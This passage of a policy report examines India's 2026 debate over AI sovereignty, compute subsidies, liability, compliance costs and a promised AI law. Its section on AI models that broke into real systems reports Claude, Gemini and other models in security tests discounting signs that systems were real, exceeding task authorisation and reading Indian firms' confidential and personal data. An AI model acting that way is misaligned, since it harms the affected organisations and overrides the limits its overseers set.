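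Little public evidence compares Sarvam's model with the leading models of late 2026. The case for it is strongest in speech and Indian languages, where foreign developers have had less reason to invest. Raghavan said about 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Even for these uses, a government department should test the alternatives on its own documents before accepting that an Indian model is better.

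The bank can now compare its three options:

| | Claude through a Mumbai data centre | Foreign open-weight model on Indian servers | Sarvam's model on Indian servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | India, if the contract covers logs | India | India |
| Processing | India | India | India |
| Ownership | American company | Foreign company, but the bank may keep and adapt its copy | Indian company |
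| Who can switch it off | Anthropic, Amazon or the US government | The bank or its Indian host | The bank or its Indian host |
| Main weakness | Can disappear overnight | Needs skilled staff and may fall behind | Probably less capable at difficult tasks |

All three options depend on imported chips, and they overlap. For example, Sarvam's new Token Factory service offers both Sarvam's models and global ones on GPUs in India.

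### Computing power

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees). Companies bid to supply computing time, so the Mission does not buy GPUs itself. Start-ups, researchers and others apply to use that time at a subsidised price. In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Four more companies joined in the second round. By May the government put the total at about 37,000 GPUs and was aiming for 100,000, ThePrint reported.

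After three rounds of bidding, the average of the lowest bids for computing time under the scheme was about ₹115 per GPU per hour, and about ₹140 for an H100. At the H100 price, running a server with eight H100s all year would cost about ₹98 lakh (9.8 million rupees), less than a bank would pay on the open market.

A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and that the government would therefore encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The official did not explain the low uptake. Start-ups may lack the money or staff to use the chips, or may find it easier to pay for a foreign model. In either case, another 10,000 GPUs will do little for self-reliance until more Indian developers have a use for them.

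The promise of guaranteed use is meant to protect the suppliers. In the new round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to applicants. Running all 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years would come to 438 million GPU-hours and cost about ₹5,000 crore at the earlier average price, almost half the mission's original budget. The actual cost will depend on the bids and on how much users pay back. The government takes over the risk of low demand from the companies, and it also commits to one generation of chips for five years, which is a long time.

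Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported in August that Yotta, a private Indian data centre company, would order 50,000 of Nvidia's next GPUs and 45,000 of its current ones, together more than twice the number in the public scheme. These chips would give India far more capacity to run models at home but leave it just as dependent on an American supplier.

Krishnan hopes to reduce that dependence with an Indian GPU in about two years, according to Prokerala's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). An Indian-designed GPU would probably still have to be made abroad, because the large chip plant under construction in Gujarat will make older types of chip. Designing chips for inference, as Vaishnaw suggested on 8 October, is a more realistic start, since running a finished model takes less powerful hardware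 than training a frontier one.

### Self-reliance or partnerships

The argument for self-reliance gained support in June from the brokerage Bernstein. It called AI "the next fighter jet" and warned that Indian companies might be left with older technology if they relied on foreign models, according to IANS's *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026). Bernstein suggested specialised models for fields such as healthcare and defence. Sandeep Shukla, director of the technology institute IIIT Hyderabad, goes further and argues that India cannot have control without manufacturing its own computing hardware, a standard that almost no country meets.

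Supporters of partnerships reply that India can gain more from using AI widely than from copying what others have built. Infosys chairman Nandan Nilekani has long argued that India should be the world's "use-case capital" for AI. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts his view with Raghavan's. Indian companies also earn money from foreign models. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products with it for banks and hospitals. In *Why India's Sovereign AI Requires Global Collaborations* (2026), Ahluwalia argues that India needs foreign partners even to achieve sovereignty in AI.

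Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, takes a position between the two, arguing that India does not have to win the race to build models but must ensure that nobody can switch off the AI it depends on. This is the most useful version of the goal because it can be applied to one service at a time. A shop's marketing chatbot can stop for 18 days without much harm, but a system that screens payments for fraud cannot.

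A policy of self-reliance would require foreign developers to process Indian data in India and would reserve sensitive government work for Indian-controlled suppliers. The experts at the December roundtable that IANS covered warned that such rules can raise costs and limit access to computing capacity. Strict rules could also lead developers to release new models late in India, or not at all. The Mastercard case suggests that large companies will comply when the rule is clear and they have a profitable business to protect. An AI company whose Indian users mostly pay nothing is less certain to comply.

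A policy of partnership would rely more on negotiation. The roundtable recommended rights to audit a system, move data out of it, run it on the customer's own premises and change suppliers. TechRepublic reported that the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" in which Indian organisations would get access to American models under agreed security conditions. India would then be asking Washington for access while regulating the companies that provide it, which could make ministers reluctant to impose heavy obligations on those companies.

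Neither contracts nor Indian law can override an American export order, and Anthropic got no warning to pass on. Regulating the Indian user would be more effective. The Reserve Bank could require banks to keep a tested substitute for any AI system they cannot run without, such as an open-weight model on a server in India. The substitute could be less capable, as long as it was good enough for the weeks it takes to find another supplier. This would cost far less than building a frontier model.

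Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that may have no office in India and no contract with the people who use their models. An AI law that put duties only on developers would be hard to enforce against these companies. If the law put the same duties on whoever hosts the model, a five-person start-up could become responsible for testing a system it did not train, and might decide that a foreign company's paid service was safer.

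## How industry and civil society responded

Companies and campaigners have been able to respond only to Vaishnaw's remarks because MeitY has delayed its consultation paper. The most detailed arguments predate the October announcement and are about an AI law in general.

Five days after the speech, Sandip Patel, who runs IBM's business in India and South Asia, called India's approach "very smart" because it did not stifle innovation and investment, according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). IBM sells software for documenting and monitoring AI models, so it could gain customers from stricter rules as well as from a growing market.

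### Whether India needs a new law

Nasscom, the main association of Indian IT companies, opposed a separate AI law in November 2025. It called the Guidelines' statement that India did not need one "a near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control*. CIO Insider reported that Nasscom wanted the government to use current laws, identify real gaps and make specific amendments before considering an overarching statute. Vaishnaw has changed his position since then, and Nasscom may have too. In June 2026 it joined the UN human rights office in urging governments and companies to turn AI principles into practical measures based on human rights, according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). This doesn't show whether Nasscom still opposes a separate law, because such measures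 are possible with or without one.

The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a trade body that says it represents small developers, asked the government to regulate harmful conduct instead of the technology in a July letter to AIGEG, *Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). If two fraudsters phone pensioners and pretend to be their grandsons, one using voice-cloning software and the other imitating the voice himself, the victims lose the same money and fraud law can punish both callers. An AI law would reach only the caller who used software, and Parliament would need a definition of AI that still made sense in five years.

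The argument is weaker when nobody has committed an offence. In 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation obtained records showing that Delhi Police treated a facial recognition result above 80% similarity as a positive match. An officer who questions the wrong person because of such a match may have followed procedure. In February 2026 the foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, argued that India's voluntary guidelines left minorities unprotected against the state's own AI systems. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) likewise calls for a risk-based law that holds the state to the same standard as business. Technology companies have little reason to campaign for this, because many of them sell to the government.

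Others saw a law as a chance for India to lead. *The door is open* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) urged the government to use legislation to set an example for emerging economies.

Some people in the industry now expect a law and want it to be clear. In August Nadkarni, an executive in the digital trust business of the IT company Persistent Systems, wrote that the question was how a central law could bring order to a growing collection of principles, sector rules and court decisions without slowing innovation. That business could win work from new legal duties. But complaints about uncertainty predate the plan for a law. In November 2024 the Carnegie Endowment reported that the government had swung between hands-off and interventionist policies since 2022, causing some confusion.

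Krishnan tried to reassure both sides in July by saying that AI platforms must follow guardrails but that regulation "shouldn't stifle innovation", according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He pointed out that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was restricting access to some frontier models. The US example is a weak argument for an Indian safety law, because Washington used export controls to keep a capability away from foreigners, which does not help a person harmed by an ordinary chatbot.

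### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot on an American company's model, and an Indian health insurer puts it on its website. The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers an operation, and she has to pay ₹4 lakh (400,000 rupees) herself.

ACT wants to place responsibility on whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce the risk. It warned that companies deploying AI systems will remove useful features instead of making them safer if the law holds them broadly liable regardless of what they control. SEBI already takes the opposite approach in Indian finance by making the firms it supervises solely responsible for the output of their AI tools. Another option is to let the customer claim full compensation from any company in the chain, with the companies dividing the cost afterwards.

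| Rule | Who pays the customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer is responsible | The insurer | The insurer may be unable to inspect or fix the model |
| Whoever could have reduced the risk is responsible | The developer, start-up or insurer, depending on what went wrong | The customer may have to prove which company was at fault |
| All are responsible to the customer | Any company she chooses | The easiest company to sue may pay for another's mistake |

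ACT's rule divides the final cost fairly between companies, but it would be hard on the customer, who can't see the start-up's tests or the developer's training records. SEBI's rule is better for her because she knows who sold her the policy. The government could combine them by making the insurer pay first and then letting it recover money from a supplier that was at fault. Ordinary law can sometimes make the company that serves the customer pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

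A start-up may find it difficult to recover the money from its supplier. Model developers' standard contracts often cap the developer's liability to a business customer at about a year's fees, and a start-up lacks the leverage to negotiate better terms with a company many times its size. If the law leaves the division of costs to contracts, the start-up could have to pay for a fault in a model it cannot inspect.

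ACT also asked the government to preserve safe harbour for parties that do not control how a system is deployed or used. This can conflict with ACT's own principle. For example, the American developer does not control the insurer's website, but it may be the only company that can stop the model from inventing policy terms. A broad safe harbour would then protect the party best able to reduce the risk.

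This request could benefit much larger companies than the ones ACT says it represents. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple had provided more than half of ACT's funding. Apple runs an app store, which distributes other companies' AI products without controlling how people use them. BSA, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft, has also long asked governments to give developers and deployers separate duties. The distinction is sensible, but a BSA member that mainly develops models has an interest in having most of the duties fall on deployers.

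Existing consumer law leaves a further gap. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, but its definition of a product refers to goods in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", so a court might decide that a model accessed over the internet is not a product. The insured customer could still complain about deficient service, which is another reason the insurer is her most practical target.

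### What compliance would cost

ACT told AIGEG that poorly designed rules would raise costs and slow deployment, especially for small businesses, but it gave no figures. Any estimate for India would depend on assumptions about the duties in the law, which the government has not decided.

The closest Indian evidence concerns other kinds of regulation. TeamLease RegTech estimated in 2025 that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer faces more than 1,450 regulatory obligations a year and spends ₹13 lakh to ₹17 lakh (1.3 million to 1.7 million rupees) on them. The company sells compliance software, so it benefits if compliance looks difficult. A software start-up also doesn't have to comply with rules on boilers or factory licences. The figure still shows that even modest new duties would add to an existing burden.

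Nasscom surveyed 574 executives in late 2025 about what prevented their companies from using AI responsibly. The most common answer was a lack of good data, at 43%, while 20% named regulatory uncertainty. A law could reduce or increase that uncertainty, depending on how clear it is. The survey did not measure compliance costs, and it reflects the opinions of executives whose companies would have to comply.

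European forecasts of the cost of complying with AI rules show how much an estimate can depend on its assumptions. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a new quality management system, which a company would need for a high-risk AI product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the highest figures to warn that the EU's AI law could cost a small business €400,000. Some of the study's researchers replied that this figure applied only to a company that sold high-risk systems and had no quality management system. Most AI products would not be high-risk, and many companies, such as makers of medical devices, already had quality management systems. The same work would cost less in India because salaries are lower.

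Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives better evidence because researchers could measure its effects after it began to apply in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have abused people's data or had hardly any users, and the GDPR covers more companies than a narrow AI law would. But new apps are hard to replace, because nobody knows in advance which of them would have succeeded.

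In December 2025, a month before South Korea's AI law took effect, the industry group Startup Alliance asked 101 AI start-ups there about their preparations, and 98% had no compliance system in place. The survey did not measure the cost of complying, but it suggests that India should publish detailed requirements well before it enforces them. The ten days platforms had to prepare for the February deepfake rules would be far too short.

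Governing technology badly also costs companies money. According to IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, which Nadkarni cites, a breach costs an organisation in India ₹255 million on average. The average was ₹213 million for organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security and ₹316 million for those that did not. IBM sells such tools, and companies that buy them may be better run in other ways, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, a calculation that includes the cost of safeguards but not of failures is biased against regulation.

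### Whether to exempt small firms

Start-ups reacted most strongly to AI regulation in March 2024, when MeitY briefly told companies to seek permission for untested models. Pratik Desai, founder of the farming chatbot company KissanAI, called himself a fool for thinking he could bring generative AI to Indian agriculture from San Francisco. Aravind Srinivas, head of the American AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. They were objecting to an approval process with no stated criteria, not to all regulation.

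ACT wanted guidance that a small team without compliance staff could follow, and clear conditions for moving a product from a pilot to wider use. It did not ask for a complete exemption. It also warned that regulatory sandboxes can exclude small companies if the application forms and deadlines suit large ones. It reasoned that writing a required 50-page risk assessment takes roughly the same number of hours whether a company has 20 customers or 20 million.

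An exemption based only on size would also cover some of the most harmful products, because a company with low turnover can still do serious harm. Two people can run an app that removes the clothes from photographs of classmates, and a ten-person company can sell hiring software to employers who screen a million applicants.

India already varies companies' duties by size. The IT Rules impose extra duties on social networks with more than five million users, and the DPDP Act lets the government exempt start-ups from some of its provisions. An AI law could similarly reduce paperwork for small companies while keeping a few duties for everyone. A small company might be exempt from an annual audit, for instance, but still have to block sexual deepfakes and tell people when software has rejected them.

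In November 2026 Nasscom asked the government for a three-year scheme to help companies develop AI services and retrain staff, and for a cybersecurity programme for small businesses, according to Prokerala's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). The government could add safety testing to such a scheme at little cost, particularly if the AI Safety Institute offered free tests in Indian languages.

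### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

Legal costs are harder for an Indian start-up to bear than for Google, which can spread them across billions of users. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found some support for this concern in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), which examined the outside technology companies that websites used before and after the GDPR. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the advantage of Google and Facebook. Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, but the increase persisted in advertising.

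A light-touch policy also favours large companies, because they already have the data, chips and customers. ACT told AIGEG that India benefits from "intense competition" in AI, but most Indian start-ups build products on models trained by others. Each start-up now has to discover the same weaknesses for itself, so these companies could gain from a law that made model developers share test results and warn customers about known faults.

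Some of the largest developers say they want regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Delhi summit in February 2026 that the world urgently needed it. Altman may well be sincere, but OpenAI can afford to comply with rules that would stop a smaller competitor. The Indian government should therefore judge each proposed duty by whether it prevents harm, and give little weight to leading companies' support.

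Foreign suppliers can also come to dominate the compliance business. According to IANS, Patel said that Infosys had started to build its own system for governing AI models but abandoned it for IBM's, which it now uses internally and for clients. A ten-person start-up would be even less able to build one. But Patel's account comes from IBM, the seller, and Infosys released a free open-source toolkit for responsible AI in 2025, so smaller companies have an Indian alternative for some of the work.

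ACT proposes that India follow international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, so that a developer can "build once and serve customers worldwide". This would help Indian start-ups that export, but it would help foreign companies more, because they may already be certified. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company could still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Marathi. India would therefore need its own product tests as well.

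MeitY will have to look closely at which companies each trade body represents. In 2023 the Internet and Mobile Association of India opposed new competition rules for large digital companies. Several Indian founders, including Anupam Mittal of the matchmaking site Shaadi.com, accused the association of speaking for the foreign technology giants among its members. The same split could reappear over AI, because an Indian company that trains models would want different rules on liability and data from a company that resells American ones.

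### Whether industry can do most of the work

Vaishnaw wants industry to take primary responsibility for AI's risks. The best argument for this is that companies have access and skills that regulators lack. An engineer at a model developer can see thousands of failed conversations in an afternoon and release a fix the same week, while a ministry might need months to amend a rule.

On 29 September, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Even before Vaishnaw spoke, industry experts interviewed by the news agency PTI disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough, though they wanted India to develop its own framework, suited to its languages, its scale and an industry that mostly builds applications, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). Rediff's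 *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reported a call for a mix of voluntary and binding measures. A week earlier, incidents involving AI agents had revived the debate over binding oversight and independent testing, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

A Nasscom survey suggests that many companies are not ready to take the lead. Of the 574 executives surveyed, only about 30% said their organisation had mature practices for responsible AI. The share was 46% at large companies and 16% at start-ups. The true figures are probably lower, because companies were describing themselves to their own trade body.

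Large companies also fail at tasks they have the resources to do. Nadkarni describes 2026 investigations into paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms. MeitY sent Meta a notice, but researchers later reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, expressed the company's regret to Vaishnaw. Advertisements are a stronger test than ordinary posts because the platform accepts money for them and can review them before anyone sees them. If Meta can miss this material, a chatbot company's promise to police itself deserves independent checks.

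Members of Parliament from both the ruling and opposition parties have proposed stricter child safety rules. Manish Tewari of the opposition Congress party proposed a bill in the 2026 monsoon session that would require online platforms to anticipate risks to children and reduce them through design. Tewari also asked the July question about whether chatbots qualify for safe harbour. Baijayant Panda of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party proposed a separate bill with age checks and parental approval for children under 13. Nadkarni did not expect Parliament to take up either bill, since both came from individual members.

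### Shared worries about government power

Companies and rights groups are often on the same side when MeitY seeks more power. At a closed meeting in April about the draft amendment to the IT Rules, participants raised concerns about users' liability, safe harbour and expanding government powers, ThePrint reported. Meta, Google, Snapchat and the Indian social network ShareChat sent representatives. Krishnan said the ministry was "open-minded" and would examine every suggestion, according to Rediff's *IT Rule Changes*.

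A dispute over WhatsApp in mid-2026 added to these concerns. MeitY sent notices about a planned username feature because fraudsters might use it to impersonate others. Nadkarni notes that the episode raised questions about whether the government was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. The risk of impersonation was real, but a company facing such a notice has no published test to meet and no deadline for the ministry's decision, though a statute could set both.

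Companies and rights groups want different limits on the government. Companies mainly want predictable rules and protection from liability. Rights groups also want a regulator that ministers cannot control, and they have criticised the Data Protection Board because the central government appoints its members. A law that gave MeitY clear powers and fixed deadlines might satisfy most of the companies, but the ministry would still judge AI systems that other parts of the government use.

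## A law is promised and the paper is delayed

On 23 October 2026 Vaishnaw told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and that India should now make a law. He promised the consultation paper in the "coming weeks", Hindustan Times reported. He gave no date, though the original deadline of 7 November was still two weeks away.

Vaishnaw said AI's risks warranted both a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for any of them. A new law would probably change more for manufacturing and most services, which lack the sector regulators that banks and insurers have.

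He also wanted human oversight of AI systems and of how people use them. The Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported this as a demand that AI always stay under human control, which is a stricter standard. For example, a bank oversees its fraud software if an employee reviews a sample of the software's decisions the next day, but it controls the software only if someone can stop it while it is wrongly blocking payments.

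Vaishnaw asked the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy ranking placed India third in 2025, so he may have meant a group that includes India. In July the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, had told a meeting in Geneva that the United Nations was the right place to reach consensus on AI governance, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). India could pursue both approaches. Three or four governments might agree within months on how to test a model's hacking skills and then take their agreement to the UN, but most of the developing countries that Singh wanted to help would have no say in the first draft.

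### What changed after December 2025

The October speech is closer to the government's earlier position than it seems. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a law covering every sector "at this stage". Vaishnaw did not say in October that the new law would cover every sector, and a short Act on a few dangerous uses would fit both statements. In September 2025 he had already said that the parts of the AI framework needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025).

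The government has changed its judgement of the risks, and Vaishnaw now considers them too high to follow the Guidelines' advice against a separate law. But MeitY does not appear to have published a new assessment, so nobody outside the government can check how high the risks must be to justify a law, or which harms count.

The position shifted in steps over ten months:

| Date | Speaker | Position |
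|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Jitin Prasada, junior IT minister | India does not need a cross-sector law at this stage |
| 11 June 2026 | Vaishnaw | India needs a new law for AI |
| 3 July 2026 | S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant | "We may need to make a new law" |
| 9 July 2026 | Krishnan | The ministry will begin discussions and drafting |
| 8 October 2026 | Vaishnaw | A consultation paper will come out within a month |
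| 23 October 2026 | Vaishnaw | The risks have crossed a threshold that calls for a law |

### The reasons officials gave

In June, Vaishnaw cited the age of the existing law as his reason. According to Nadkarni, he told the Press Trust of India that the world of AI is very different from the world in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. That was also true in December, when the government still preferred to rely on the Act.

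Krishnan gave a fuller explanation at a cybersecurity event on 3 July. He said existing laws, with new rules under them, had dealt adequately with early concerns such as deepfakes and labour issues, but that new threats might need more (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He said "the time is getting right" for regulation.

Later that month the government still described AI-enabled hacking mainly as a problem to address with training and better defences. Prasada warned the Lok Sabha on 30 July that AI could automate the search for targets and help attackers exploit software flaws faster, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). He listed measures including software that detects malicious websites, a certificate for security professionals, and exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations.

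On 21 September, ministry sources said India had no reason to slow its AI work. They argued that calls for a pause were aimed at frontier models, while most Indian developers build applications, according to Business Standard's ministry news page, *It Ministry* (2026). That distinction is reasonable for deciding what Indian companies may build, but it leaves India exposed to other countries' models.

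### What else may have moved the government

Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change, according to EconoTimes, so any link to a particular event is an inference. Andhra Jyothy reported, as background to his speech, that there was worldwide concern about AI models breaking their restrictions and acting in secret, and that the heads of AI companies were asking for laws. It did not attribute either point to Vaishnaw.

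Vaishnaw first called for a law in an interview on 11 June, the day before the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, so the restriction cannot have prompted his call. It may have strengthened the case for a law afterwards.

By then, Indian regulators were worried about frontier models and hacking. Nadkarni reported that in early June the Reserve Bank gave banks and other firms until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against frontier AI. On 5 June a deputy governor confirmed that the Reserve Bank had issued advisories and that the government was also discussing Mythos-class models. This supports the view that security concerns contributed to the change. It also shows that a sector regulator could act on those concerns within weeks and without an AI law.

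The incidents that followed better explain why Vaishnaw's language hardened in October. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, published its most serious warning about AI agents on 15 October, between his two speeches.

### AI models that broke into real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first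 known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta confirmed a similar case.

Indian organisations were among the victims of such tests. The advisory of 15 October, rated "critical" in CERT-In's *Advisories*, reports that several AI developers had told the agency about models that reached live Indian systems during research and evaluation. The models went beyond what their tasks authorised and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

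None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions. The advisory states that the developer found and reported the intrusion in every disclosed case, although *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026) says only that most of the organisations were unaware.

How the models got in helps to explain this. Suppose a programmer at an Indian retailer accidentally leaves a password for the company's cloud database in a public code repository. An agent finds the password and logs in. The retailer's security software treats this as an ordinary login because the password is valid, so the agent may copy thousands of customer records without setting off an alarm. In the cases CERT-In described, agents used exposed credentials and cloud accounts with excessive permissions, and found and reused the same credential in separate operations.

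CERT-In's own investigators found a different problem. Criminals had run a campaign against Indian organisations for money, using freely available AI hacking tools. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Some victims fixed only part of the weakness and suffered a larger attack within days, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

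Nadkarni cites an IBM report that classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as "AI-generated". The share is hard to interpret because an attacker may use AI only to write a convincing email.

### Whether these cases call for an AI law

CERT-In traced all the recent incidents to conventional weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, which a human hacker could also have exploited. A company that fixed these weaknesses would have kept out both the test agents and the criminals. On this evidence, India could reduce the danger considerably by enforcing ordinary security rules.

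Faster attacks weaken that argument. An organisation that takes two days to notice an intrusion could once have limited the damage, but it can't when the attack finishes in three hours. The test cases also involved a failure that no Indian victim could have prevented, since only the developer could have kept its experiment off the internet. The experts Aryan interviewed wanted companies to limit what each account can reach and to separate AI tests from live systems. They also wanted mandatory human oversight of agents whose actions have serious or irreversible consequences.

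Reporting is the clearest legal gap. CERT-In's 2022 directions require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told of them. The retailer in the example noticed nothing, so its six hours would begin only when somebody told it. Ministry sources said in September that a duty to report agent incidents already existed and that the ministry was tightening requirements for the content and timing of reports, according to Business Standard. Yet three weeks later CERT-In described the developers' disclosures as voluntary. If a foreign developer has no clear duty to report what its model did to an Indian company, India depends on the developer to disclose it voluntarily.

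### The rise in attacks abroad

Other governments saw AI-assisted attacks increase over the same months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Investigators suspect AI was used in many of these breaches but have not confirmed it in every case.

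The British agency published its findings on 24 November, a month after Vaishnaw's speech, so they cannot have influenced it, but they support what he said about growing risk. However, the agency, like CERT-In, found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not a new kind of attack. It also said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

### The missed deadline

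MeitY did not publish the paper by the 7 November deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concern over AI and encryption.

The best-known encryption findings came out on 30 November. They could have prompted further revisions to the paper in December, but they cannot explain why it was not ready three weeks earlier, unless the ministry knew of them in advance. The agent incidents fit the dates better, because CERT-In's warning came a week after Vaishnaw set the deadline. Officials who had been writing mainly about deepfakes and the safe use of AI products might reasonably have decided to add a chapter on agents.

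### The encryption findings

Banks, messaging apps and government websites use encryption that a large enough quantum computer could break. Engineers have therefore begun to replace it with lattice cryptography, which hides a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice systems, with results found by an internal Claude model (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than the exponential time designers hope an attacker will need. For a problem of size n = 1,000, for example, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰¹ steps, while one that takes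 n^(log₂ n) would need about 10³⁰.

The attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards for the new encryption, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Its panel of cryptographers expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the switch. In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch because of other, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber agency said those discoveries were separate from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

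The practical problem for India is how long it takes to replace encryption. A bank uses encryption in its phone app, its card terminals and its links to other banks, and may not have a complete list of where it does so. CERT-In already publishes technical guidelines on making such lists. An AI law could not make encryption stronger, but it could require a developer to warn the government before publishing a serious attack.

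According to Business Standard, CERT-In found that eMudhra's certificate keys were compromised in October because the numbers used to make them were not random enough, which is a simpler cause than advanced AI.

### Prudent revision or lost momentum

The case for revision is that a paper written in early October could have been out of date by December. If it had covered only deepfakes and consumer products, companies and researchers would have commented on those subjects, and MeitY would have needed a second consultation on agents and frontier models. The ministry's permission advisory of March 2024 shows the risk of rushing. A month's delay is also short compared with the years an Act usually takes.

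A consultation paper can be published unfinished because respondents can correct it. MeitY could have released it on time with a list of open questions about agents, then added a supplement on encryption in December. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so if each advance justifies another revision, the ministry will never find a good time to publish.

The history of other Indian digital measures supports both readings:

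| Measure | First step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Expert white paper, November 2017 | The government withdrew its first bill in August 2022; Parliament passed the second in August 2023 |
| Telecommunications | Consultation paper, July 2022 | Draft bill two months later; Parliament passed the Act in December 2023 |
| Digital India Act | Ministry presentation, March 2023 | No bill has reached Parliament |
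| Broadcasting | Draft bill, November 2023 | The government recalled a second draft in August 2024 |
| Online gaming ban | Bill introduced in Parliament, 20 August 2025 | Both Houses passed it by the next day |

Telecommunications is the most encouraging precedent because Vaishnaw was also the minister in charge and the process began with a consultation paper, which led to an Act 17 months later. The Digital India Act is the most discouraging because MeitY itself proposed it and had meant to use it to regulate AI. Nadkarni suggested in July that the government might include its AI provisions in a wider revision of the IT Act that had been in progress for some time. That would make sense legally, but the AI law would then depend on a project that has already stalled.

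Vaishnaw's deadlines tend to be optimistic. The Week reported in September 2025 that he hoped to launch the AI governance framework by 28 September, and MeitY released it 38 days late. In August 2023 he expected the DPDP Act to take effect within about ten months, but its first provisions took effect after 27 months. The government eventually delivered in both cases, so the consultation paper is more likely to be late than abandoned.

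The delay of a separate paper on AI and copyright gives more reason for doubt. The committee expected to finish the paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Another department runs that committee, so the delay is weak evidence about MeitY, but it shows that an Indian consultation on AI can stop without anyone formally cancelling it.

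Workload may explain more of the delay than either reading. Business Standard reported that MeitY was also dealing that autumn with the eMudhra leak, news publishers' Supreme Court challenge to the DPDP Act, and advisories to social networks about political protests. The ministry had announced in July that it would begin drafting AI regulation, so it had had about four months when the deadline passed.

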